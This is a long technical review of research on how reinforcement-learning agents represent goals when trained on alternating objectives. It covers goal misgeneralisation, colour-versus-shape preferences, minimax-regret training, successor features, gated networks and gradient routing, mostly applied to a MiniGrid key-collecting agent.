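The proof requires separate inputs for each colour. MiniGrid's one-hot code, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, provides them. An encoding with one input for each combination, such as "blue key", would work equally well. The exchange would not work with MiniGrid's basic encoding, described in the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, because it uses a single number for colour and so has no separate blue and yellow columns to exchange. Grey is also a poor choice for the new colour because the ball is grey. After an exchange with blue, the agent would see a blue ball, which it never saw in training.

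In the current game, no behavioural test can distinguish an agent whose goal is yellow keys from one whose goal is blue keys but which mistakes yellow for blue, because the two could have identical action probabilities in every view. Looking inside the network can help. If PPO switches the agent from blue to purple by relabelling colours, the actual change in the first layer should resemble the change produced by swapping the blue and purple columns. The researcher can calculate both changes and measure the angle between them. The swap also provides a benchmark for size. It alters 6,400 weights and works on any network, so a graft that needs more weights than that is less localised than a generic edit.

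The agent's behaviour could distinguish the two cases in a modified game where colour has a second role that never depends on the objective. Suppose stepping on a blue floor tile always ends the episode with a reward of −1, while yellow tiles are safe. An agent whose colour inputs had been exchanged would collect yellow keys, but it would also avoid yellow tiles and walk onto blue ones. If the edit had changed only the goal, the agent would collect yellow keys and still avoid blue tiles. This test would not detect an edit in a later layer that relabelled only the keys, although such an edit is much closer to changing the goal.

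The coloured tiles would also strengthen the test for a reusable module, in which PPO trains only the suspected goal weights to collect yellow keys. The researcher should choose those weights using only blue and purple checkpoints, and exclude any attached to the colour inputs. If the agent learns much faster this way than when PPO trains the same number of randomly chosen weights, and it still avoids blue tiles, relabelled inputs could not explain the result.

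## What agents pursue in new situations after a sequence of objectives

A checkpoint with a return of 0.95 under the blue objective ends nearly every episode by picking up the blue key, but several goals would produce that behaviour. In the game from CatGoddess's write-up, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, an agent could seek blue, or it could avoid purple and the third key's colour and take whichever key is left. Both goals would earn the same return in every blue phase.

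Langosco and colleagues compared this ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward from behaviour but find that several rewards fit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The ambiguity also matters when editing the network, because a graft that transfers "avoid purple" could look exactly like one that transfers "collect blue".

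### Goals that fit a blue phase

At least four goals would make an agent behave in the same way throughout a blue phase:

- collect the blue key
- avoid purple and every colour that the third key can have, and take any other key
- collect anything blue, whether or not it is a key
- collect blue if possible and purple otherwise.

A researcher can tell them apart by putting the agent in rooms that training did not contain.

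| Objects in the room | Blue key | Avoid other colours | Anything blue | Blue, then purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, purple and yellow keys | Blue key | Blue key | Blue key | Blue key |
| Purple key, yellow key, key of a new colour | No preference | New key | No preference | Purple key |
| Purple key, yellow key, blue box | No preference | Blue box or nothing | Blue box | Purple key |
| Purple and yellow keys only | No preference | Nothing | No preference | Purple key |

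The second room needs some preparation. MiniGrid has six colours, and the third key can be any of them except blue and purple, so training may already have used all six. The researcher could train new agents without green keys. Weight decay would then shrink the weights attached to the unused green inputs, so the network would eventually respond to a green key much as it would to a colourless one. With the existing checkpoints, the researcher could present a colourless key by setting all six colour inputs to zero. Either key is an unfamiliar input, so the researcher should also check that the agent still walks and dodges normally.

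In the rooms without a blue key, which key the agent picks up matters more than whether it picks one up. Every key earned a reward of at least 0.1 in training, so even an agent that strongly prefers blue has a reason to pick up another colour. Taking purple in 60% of 400 episodes that ended with a purple or yellow key would be four standard errors above an even split. The researcher should repeat the test on purple checkpoints with the colours reversed.

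### Colour, shape and accidents of the input

The best-known case of an ambiguous object is the maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the agent often could not see the line in the original test. The program shrank each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent received it, which made the line invisible in about half of the levels they sampled and the gem invisible in only about 20%.

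They removed this problem by using a small 5x5 maze with pure colours, then trained more than 1,000 agents, varying only the random seed within each experiment. A trained agent reached an object in four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time, so they treated an agent that reached one object first in 80% of episodes as fully preferring it.

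The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This change is odd if each agent had learned either "yellow" or "line", because the red and green objects are both lines and neither is yellow.

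They attribute this to how computers store colour. An image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. If it relies on red, a green line hardly shows up and the yellow gem is the only visible target. If it relies on green, it can see both objects, and the green line has the familiar shape. The choice of channel is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

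The evidence only partly supports this explanation. With a black background, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as the explanation implies, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. These agents should have had no choice of channel, yet they split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers could not explain.

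They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of these agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If such an outlier occurs once in 500 runs, CatGoddess's ten seeds would have only a 2% chance of including one. Seeds may also differ in more ordinary ways, so a researcher who identifies the goal of one key agent should not assume that the other nine share it.

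The accident with colour channels is unlikely in the key game because blue and purple have separate inputs. In a normal image, purple is a mixture of red and blue, so an agent that relied on the blue channel would detect both the blue and purple keys. The three keys also have the same shape, and the agent must choose between them in every episode, so it cannot succeed by learning only to recognise keys.

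### Preferences left over from an earlier objective

In 2026, researchers tested what happens when an agent learns one goal after another. They also developed latent policy gradients, a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained PPO agents in 8x8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. The training objects were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Some agents learned to reach a single object, while others trained on one object and then on a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor. The first analysis covered 108 agents and the full study covered 298.

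Each trained agent then faced a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. These covered every pair that can be made from 24 objects, some of which were green or had one of two unfamiliar shapes. From the choices, the researchers gave every object an Elo score for each agent, as in chess rankings. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is

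$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Reaching neither object had a score of 0. When the researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairings, they could predict the preferred object in the remaining quarter with 89.7% accuracy, leaving out near-ties. Most of an agent's choices therefore fitted a single ranking of objects.

Shape generally influenced the rankings more than colour, the opposite of what the agent that chose the yellow gem would suggest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. An agent trained on a red cross, however, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The two studies used different networks and images, so neither supports a general rule about whether colour or shape becomes the goal.

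Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents as a group, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in otherwise similar agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

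When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross valued red even more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

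The agents' returns often dropped when the goal switched, then recovered rapidly. This happened after a single switch, so quick relearning does not always require repeated alternation. In some runs returns did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent had already learned to pursue. The published curves show only selected agents, but they are consistent with shared skills accounting for much of the recovery.

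### Latent policy gradients

The method describes an agent's preferences with ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape, although the network has 4.8 million weights. Let $\phi$ be a list of ten zeros and ones that marks an object's colour and shape. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a matrix that determines how quickly training raises the value of each feature and how much it affects the others. If the object is the only one in the maze, the model gives the agent a probability $\Pi = e^v/(1 + e^v)$ of pursuing it.

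The model then simulates training by changing $w$ to increase

$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi), \qquad h(\Pi) = -\Pi\log\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log(1-\Pi)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy bonus, which is highest at $\Pi = 1/2$ and keeps $\Pi$ from approaching 1. The slope of $J$ with respect to $\Pi$ is $1 - \tau v$, so learning stops when $v = 1/\tau$. The researchers estimated $\tau$ as 0.698, which gives a final $v$ of about 1.43 and a final $\Pi$ of about 81%.

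Without a distractor, every update moves $w$ in the same direction, $S^T\phi$. If training continues until learning stops, the total change is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w}{|S^T\phi|^2}\,S^T\phi$$

Training on the first goal moves the agent to the nearest point at which the object has the value $1/\tau$. All such points form a hyperplane, which is like a line or flat surface but in more dimensions. Training on a second goal moves the agent to the nearest point on that goal's own hyperplane. The linear model of alternating goals moves between solutions in much the same way.

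For example, suppose there are two features, $S$ has no effect, and the final value is 1. We can write the agent's values for red and for crosses as a pair. An agent that starts at $(0, 0)$ and trains on a red cross moves to the nearest point where the values add up to 1, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If earlier training has already raised the value of red to 0.8, the agent starts at $(0.8, 0)$. The red cross is then only 0.2 short of its final value, so each feature gains 0.1 and the agent finishes at $(0.9, 0.1)$. Both agents reach the red cross equally reliably, but the second has learned almost nothing about crosses.

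Adding diamonds as a third feature reproduces the other findings.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value because training on a red cross changes only the values of red and cross. Red gains value twice, while the cross ends with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. If the order is reversed, the diamond has this disadvantage instead.

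The fitted matrix $S$ accounts for the difference between crosses and diamonds. Under $S$, for an agent that starts with no preferences, shape contributes about 67% of a red cross's final value but only about 44% of a red diamond's. This agrees with the choices of the two agents trained on those objects.

Across all the agents, the fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairings that were not near-ties. Accuracy was 79.0% on a measure that excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on agents held back from the fitting. The average divergence between its predicted choices and the actual ones was 0.151 on the full data and 0.153 on the held-back agents, compared with 0.368 for a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability.

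In a harder test, the model was fit only to agents with one goal and then used to predict the preferences of agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the most recent goal, so the earlier goal clearly mattered. The order of the goals mattered less. On the full data, a version that treated all of an agent's goals as simultaneous had an error of 0.153, barely worse than the complete model.

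This evidence is limited because the study used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The ten numbers describe the agent's choices and do not correspond to known parts of its network. The model's accuracy is not evidence of a goal module, because an agent's preferences can be easy to summarise even if they depend on weights scattered through every layer.

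### What this predicts for two alternating keys

The maze study did not include rapid alternation, so applying its model to the key agent requires inference. Suppose first that each room contained only one key, blue in the blue phases and purple in the purple ones. The features would be "key", "blue" and "purple". If $S$ again has no effect and the final value is 1, alternating between the two goals brings the agent to values of 2/3 for "key" and 1/3 for each colour. Each key then has a total value of 1, so the feature values don't need to change at the next switch. The agent would have learned to collect keys of either colour.

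In the actual game, the keys compete. The model can include this competition by reducing the values of the alternatives while it raises the value of the rewarded object. If $\Pi_j$ is the probability of choosing key $j$, an update in a blue phase changes the values in proportion to

$$\phi_{\text{blue key}} - \sum_j \Pi_j\,\phi_j$$

An agent that has learned to collect purple keys might start a blue phase by choosing the purple key with probability 0.90, the blue key with 0.05, the third key with 0.04 and nothing with 0.01. If we ignore the reward of 0.1 for a wrong key, the value of "blue" changes in proportion to $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, "purple" to $-0.90$, the third colour to $-0.04$ and "key" to $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. So the agent's interest in keys hardly changes, while its preferences for blue and purple move quickly in opposite directions.

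This would produce the observed quick recovery without requiring a single setting that holds the target colour, because the model keeps a separate value for each colour. A checkpoint from a blue phase should also keep collecting keys in a room with no blue key, since the value of "key" carries over from phase to phase.

It is harder to predict whether that checkpoint would choose a purple key or a yellow one. Purple was the rewarded colour one phase earlier, and such preferences tended to persist in the mazes. But the maze agents usually had no reason to unlearn their first goal, whereas the key agent learns in every blue phase to pass over a purple key that is always present. Yellow keys appear in only some episodes, so the agent gets less practice at avoiding them. If blue checkpoints usually chose purple over yellow, the earlier objective would still be influencing them, even though the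 influence was not visible in their returns on the blue objective.

The biggest gap in this inference is the step from two long stages to many short ones. A maze agent changed goals at most once, while the key agent changes goals every 15 rollouts and may not reach the point where learning stops. The model that ignored the order of goals succeeded on the maze agents, but it would fail completely on the key agent, because a late blue checkpoint and the purple one after it have opposite preferences despite nearly the same total experience of each colour.

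The 2026 forum post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* discusses how the speed of switching might matter. It suggests that a system trained on changing objectives may learn one strategy that works for all of them, a set of strategies with a way to choose between them, or a strategy that each training phase partly overwrites. The post calls the last outcome "strategy churn" and predicts it when the objectives conflict and the system cannot tell which one applies. By this account, the key agent should keep the skills its objectives share, while each phase partly overwrites its colour preference.

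One commenter on the post argued that a single abrupt switch gives a system no incentive to learn when to use each strategy, because the newest one is always right. Repeated switching might provide that incentive, but only if something in the observation distinguishes the phases, which is not the case in the key game. Another commenter described an experiment in which a transformer learned regression problems while the set of problems changed. It could either keep updating its memory of the current set or learn a general method that also handled past and future ones. The more slowly the problems changed, the more likely it was to keep updating its memory. If the same applied to the key agent, short phases would favour learning structure that is useful for both key colours. But the agent could not fully adopt a general method as the transformer did, because no method can collect the right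 key without information about the current objective.

### Choosing training situations that separate goals

Varying the coin's position in CoinRun helped because it created situations in which the candidate goals led to different actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such situations are necessary and whether a program can find them. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal in that level.

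Ordinary training maximises average return, so rare levels get little weight. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy and fails in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such a policy always exists when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the permitted shortfall in average return. Their theorem does not establish how likely training is to find it.

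They proposed to minimise the agent's worst-case regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary chooses the levels where this difference is largest for the agent to train on. If the agent ignores the true goal, the adversary will choose distinguishing levels, however rare they originally were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on the true goal, on any mixture of the available levels it later faces. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. When it cannot, as in the key game, the guarantee weakens by the regret that even the best fixed policy cannot avoid.

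In three grid games, ordinary PPO training on randomly generated levels led to goal misgeneralisation until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method combined an adversary that edited levels with a solver that calculated the best possible return. Agents trained with it learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

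Without the solver, the program had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return it had seen. This worked poorly in a game with keys and chests, where an agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. None of the methods could amplify distinguishing levels that the program never generated, although in a further test the editing method succeeded when its edits could create them. The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable in these unusual levels.

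The standard key game has no levels that separate "collect blue" from "avoid the other colours", so a regret-based method would not find any. The designer would have to add rooms such as those in the table of blue-phase goals and decide what the agent should do in them. For example, the current reward scheme does not define whether a blue box should count as blue.

If the adversary could choose the objective as well as the room, minimising worst-case regret would produce an agent with no colour preference. A fixed policy that picked blue or purple with equal probability would earn 0.525 under either objective, a regret of 0.425, whereas one that always picked blue would have a regret of 0.85 whenever purple was the target. The adversary therefore has to work within each phase, but just after a switch the agent has a regret of about 0.85 in nearly every room. Regret can be used to identify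 the rooms that distinguish one goal from another only once the agent has mostly relearned the colour, and by then much of a 15-rollout phase may be over.

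## Agents that are told their objective and training that separates goals

CatGoddess's agent has to relearn its colour preference after every switch because nothing in its observation shows which key is worth more. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent its goal as an input, or by training the agent so that each goal has its own place in the network. These agents are useful for comparison because the designer knows where their goals are.

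### Goals as inputs

A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of its goal along with its observation. For example, *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus nerve stimulation* uses PPO to train a network to control a simulated heart. The network receives the current heart rate and blood pressure and a target for each. It trains on many targets, and changing the target inputs after training changes the heart rate and blood pressure it steers toward.

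Telling the agent its objective in the key game would take only two extra inputs, one set to 1 in blue phases and the other in purple phases. A single policy could then earn about 0.95 under each objective, whereas a policy with fixed weights and without these inputs cannot average more than 0.525. The inputs would add 256 weights to the actor's first layer, and switching them would act like changing that layer's 128 biases. Training without the inputs can spread the change over every weight.

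The cued agent's goal is separable, since anyone can switch it without changing the agent's skills, but it may not be reusable. If the designer adds a third goal input for yellow and leaves it at 0 throughout training, the input's weights get no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Setting the input to 1 after training would then have almost no effect. The heart controller handles new targets better, because a heart rate of 72 lies between 70 and 75, while a one-hot code makes yellow unrelated to blue and purple.

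A better code might describe the keys and the goal by their amounts of red, green and blue. The network could then learn to compare each key's colour with the goal's, which might work even for colours it had never pursued. Training would have to include enough target colours for the network to learn this comparison, because with only two it could memorise a response to each.

### Successor features

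Another design makes the goal a short list of numbers that the agent uses to calculate the value of its actions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward at each timestep is

$$r = \phi \cdot w$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features describing what just happened and $w$ is a list of how much each feature is worth. The features stay the same when the objective changes, and only $w$ differs.

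In the key game, $\phi$ could have four entries, which mark picking up the blue key, picking up the purple key, picking up the third key and hitting the ball. Ignoring the small penalty for taking longer, the two objectives are

$$w_{\text{blue}} = (1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ -1), \qquad w_{\text{purple}} = (0.1,\ 1,\ 0.1,\ -1)$$

For a policy $\pi$, the agent learns a list $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ of successor features. These are the expected totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, with later events counting for less according to a discount factor $\gamma$:

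$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E\big[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots\big]$$

Multiplying both sides by $w$ turns each $\phi$ into a reward, so the expected return is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

An episode of the key game ends at the first pickup or collision, so when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the entries of $\psi$ are roughly the probabilities of the four endings. Suppose a policy for collecting blue keys has $\psi = (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02)$ for its best action, and a policy for collecting purple keys has $\psi = (0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02)$ for its best action.

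| Value of $w$ | Return of the blue policy | Return of the purple policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: (1, 0.1, 0.1, −1) | 0.924 | 0.096 |
| Purple: (0.1, 1, 0.1, −1) | 0.096 | 0.924 |
| Third key: (0.1, 0.1, 1, −1) | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The agent calculates the value of every action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They proved that, if the values are exact, the agent performs at least as well as the best stored policy, and it can do better because it can follow different policies in different situations. Replacing $w_{\text{blue}}$ with $w_{\text{purple}}$ makes the agent start collecting purple keys immediately. Unlike the critic's values in a PPO agent, these values determine which actions the agent takes.

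So $w$ is a separable goal, localised in four known numbers, but such a goal is reusable only to the extent that the agent's skills can serve its new values. Setting $w$ to the third-key objective still fails. Each stored policy is worth 0.096 under that objective, and combining them hardly helps. If the third key is in front of the agent, "pick up" has a value of 1, so the agent takes it. If the agent first has to turn towards the key, the calculation assumes that it will then follow the blue or the purple policy, both of which lead elsewhere. Turning towards the third key is therefore valued no higher than fetching a blue key, which is worth 0.1.

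Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return the agent loses by relying on its stored policies. With exact values, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j |w - w_j|$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest possible length of $\phi$ and the $w_j$ are the objectives the agent has already learned. An agent should therefore do well on an objective close to a familiar one. The objective for the third key lies about 1.27 from both $w_{\text{blue}}$ and $w_{\text{purple}}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the formula permits a loss of about 51, but returns in this game lie between −1 and 1, so the guarantee is empty.

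### Which policies the agent needs

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a schedule similar to alternating keys. An agent moved through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 timesteps, the rewards for the classes changed to a new random combination, for 250 combinations in total. Each time, the program stored the current successor features and began a new set, while the agent estimated the new $w$ from the rewards it received. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, which in turn did about twice as well as ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly. The agent did not need a cue, but its program had to use the timing of each change to protect what the agent had learned before. PPO, by contrast, keeps training the same key-collecting network and overwrites its old preference.

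In a second test, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. However, the designers had given it features that measured the distance to all 12 targets, so it could already represent each new goal. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, and reported that agents found good policies for unseen tasks almost instantly.

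New values of $w$ can produce behaviour that the agent never practised. In an experiment in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), an agent learned one policy for collecting "coffee" and one for collecting "food" on a 10x10 grid. When the researchers gave coffee a positive value and food a negative one, the agent collected coffee and avoided food straight away, although it had never trained to avoid anything. An agent that learned this task from scratch eventually did better. The researchers caution that the combined policy can miss the best route if that route includes a step that no stored policy would take.

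Alver and Precup (2021) proved in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* that one policy per feature can be enough for every possible $w$. Each policy must collect its own feature and none of the others, which a designer can encourage by rewarding that feature and penalising the rest. The agent can then earn the highest possible total reward for any $w$, though it may take longer than necessary. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, so it does not cover the key game, where the ball moves randomly. Even so, adding a policy for the third key would fix the failure in the table.

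No value of $w$ can make the agent seek yellow keys in particular, because the third feature in $\phi$ covers every colour except blue and purple and so doesn't distinguish yellow from green. An agent trained by alternating blue and purple may lack both a way to represent the goal of collecting yellow keys and a policy for pursuing it. If it fails to collect them after an edit, a researcher would have to find out whether the representation, the policy or both are missing.

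### One network with many cued tasks

Successor features keep the goal separate because the designer built the agent that way. In an ordinary network with a cue, training can determine how the work is divided. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20 related tasks and found that its activity formed clusters. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used a similar design with 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* to find out what the network was reusing. One of 15 inputs was always set to 1 to indicate the current task.

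In one task, the network received a direction, stored it through a delay and then responded in the same direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks stored the direction as a position on the same ring of stable activity patterns, called a ring attractor. While the direction was visible, before the delay, the cue for the task determined which part of the ring the network's activity moved towards. When the researchers changed one task's cue into the other's in small steps, the stable patterns mostly moved smoothly from one arrangement to the other.

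Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. When they restricted units to positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired particular parts of the network's performance. The clusters corresponded to jobs that several tasks shared, such as remembering a direction. After learning some tasks, a network could learn new ones quickly by rearranging its existing motifs.

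Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still reused their motifs, so sharing did not depend on a shortage of units. Csordás and colleagues' feedforward networks did not share addition between two sums in this way, perhaps because each sum had its own inputs and outputs, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' two memory tasks shared theirs.

These results make it plausible that a cued key agent would use the same walking skill for different colours, with the cue selecting the target. They are weaker evidence about an uncued agent, because the two-task networks always had a cue to help them organise what they learned. They also practised both tasks in interleaved batches, so they never went long enough without either task to forget it.

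Theory also suggests that networks do not reliably separate the parts of a task on their own. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies linear networks that can fit their data either by learning a general rule or by memorising each example. One dataset has eight objects, each described by its size, shape and colour and by an input that identifies that object alone. A network that learns only the rule needs three suitable examples, and four random ones are enough 91% of the time. A network that also relies on the identifying inputs needs all eight.

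Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary network trained by gradient descent mixes the two kinds of input, for every dataset of this type. A network with built-in modules learned the rule cleanly only if the division between modules exactly matched the division in the data. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks that read numbers from 0 to 999. For the key agent, the general rule would be "walk to the target, whatever its colour", and the alternative a separate habit for each colour and position. The theory gives some reason to expect a mixture, but it applies to supervised learning with fixed data and does not cover alternating rewards.

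### Gates that learn to switch without a cue

One experiment comes close to CatGoddess's schedule and does produce separate modules. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, alternated two tasks in blocks without telling the network which was in force or when it changed. Each task was to reproduce the outputs of a fixed matrix, and the two matrices gave unrelated answers to the same input. The network's output was

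$$y = c_1 W_1 x + c_2 W_2 x$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are single numbers called gates. Gradient descent trained both the matrices and the gates. The gates learned about 43 times as fast as the weights, and a penalty encouraged them to stay positive and add up to 1.

In the first few blocks, both matrices changed to fit the current task. Small differences between them then grew. If $W_1$ was slightly better at the first task, its gate opened wider during that task, so it received more of the training, which made its gate respond faster next time. Eventually each matrix specialised in one task, and the network switched tasks by changing only its gates. It recovered faster after a switch as training went on. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the flexible regime.

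Trained without the penalty and the difference in speed, the same network stayed in the "forgetful regime", where both matrices kept following the current task and each switch overwrote what they had learned. It also reached a low error in the early blocks, but it recovered more slowly as training continued. The penalty alone does not favour specialisation, since two gates fixed at 0.5 satisfy it perfectly.

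An exact solution shows how fast gates protect the weights. Let $s$ measure how specialised the matrices are, from 0 if they do not differ to 1 if each does only its own task. Let $g = c_1 - c_2$, which goes from 1 to −1 during a switch. For a network that starts fully specialised,

$$s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\,(1 - g^2)}$$

where $\tau_c$ and $\tau_w$ are the times that the gates and weights need to change. Halfway through the switch, $g$ is 0. If the gates and weights are equally fast, $s$ has fallen to about 0.71, but with gates 43 times as fast, it has fallen only to 0.99.

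Longer blocks increased specialisation even when total training stayed the same. This might also hold for the key agent, but only if it had something that worked like a gate. Without it, longer phases would mainly give the agent more time to forget.

Sandbrink and colleagues then removed the built-in gates and trained an ordinary two-layer linear network. When the second layer had a penalty and a faster learning rate, the first layer divided into a group of units for each task, and the second layer learned to choose between the groups. Without the penalty, the network stayed forgetful. This is the most direct evidence in the literature on whether alternating objectives alone create modules, and in this network they did not. The key agent has weight decay, but weight decay shrinks every layer alike, and ordinary PPO training does not make one layer learn much faster than the rest.

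The comparison has limits. The two matrices had nothing in common, so at each switch a forgetful network lost everything it had learned, whereas the key agent can keep its ability to walk and dodge. The flexible network was also given the correct output for every input, while the key agent learns how much reward a key gives only by picking one up. Sandbrink and colleagues got similar results from a nonlinear image classifier that alternated between two ways of labelling handwritten digits, but they had already trained it to about 90% accuracy on one of them before the alternation began.

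Their result suggests a simple check on CatGoddess's runs. If the key agent is developing gates, later switches should become faster and change mainly a small group of weights. Faster switching alone would not be enough evidence, because it could also happen if training brought the weights close to the solutions for both colours.

Even the flexible network's modules are only partly reusable. After learning tasks A, B and C, the network quickly learned their sums, such as A + B. With a separate gate for each output, it also quickly learned tasks that took some outputs from one task and some from another. But all of these new tasks combine ones it had already learned. If a key-collecting agent had one module for collecting blue keys and another for collecting purple keys, no setting of its gates would make it walk to a yellow key.

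### Deciding where each goal is learned

A designer who knows which objective is active can choose which part of the network learns it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the gradients during training, so that each piece of data updates only the parts of the network the designer assigned to it. The whole network still produces the output.

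Researchers trained an agent on a 5x5 grid with two special squares, "diamond" and "ghost". They wanted it to go to the diamond, but they often could not tell which square it had reached. The policy contained two small networks, called experts, and a third network that set the balance between them. When the researchers could identify the square the agent had reached, the update changed only the expert for that square and taught the third network to rely on it. All other episodes updated the whole policy as usual. After training, the researchers turned off the ghost expert.

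The remaining policy headed for diamonds even when neither square was identifiable. The method worked to some extent when the researchers could identify only 1% of squares, and at 5% it did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as much labelling. One of those methods penalised the agent for reaching an identifiable ghost. The agent could observe which squares were identifiable, so it learned to avoid identifiable ghosts and to seek other ghosts if they were close. Another agent, trained only on labelled episodes, never learned the task.

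Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with so few labels to an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled episodes have created useful features in one expert, that expert also reduces the error in unlabelled episodes, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

Separation can reduce performance. In a 0.7-billion-parameter language model, the researchers directed what it learned from 20 virology-related words into a chosen set of units. Deleting those units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text, as intended, but also by 1.94 on ordinary text. Brief further training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After a little retraining on virology as well, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The method is also sensitive to its settings. The gridworld agent could work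 only because one expert produced sensible behaviour without the other.

Gradient routing would suit the key game because the experimenter always knows the phase. Blue phases could update one expert and purple phases another, so neither would overwrite the other, and the observation would still contain no cue. The experimenter would choose the colour by setting the balance between the experts. The agent would also serve as a control for the search methods in earlier sections. If probes and weight grafts could not find the goal in an agent whose experts hold it by design, their failure on CatGoddess's agent would be very weak evidence that the goal is absent there.

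### Penalising connections between clusters

Training can also encourage modules without specifying what they should do. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the units of a layer into equal groups before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure, clusterability, is the sum of the squared weights within groups divided by the sum of all the squared weights. For two inputs and two outputs with weights

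$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

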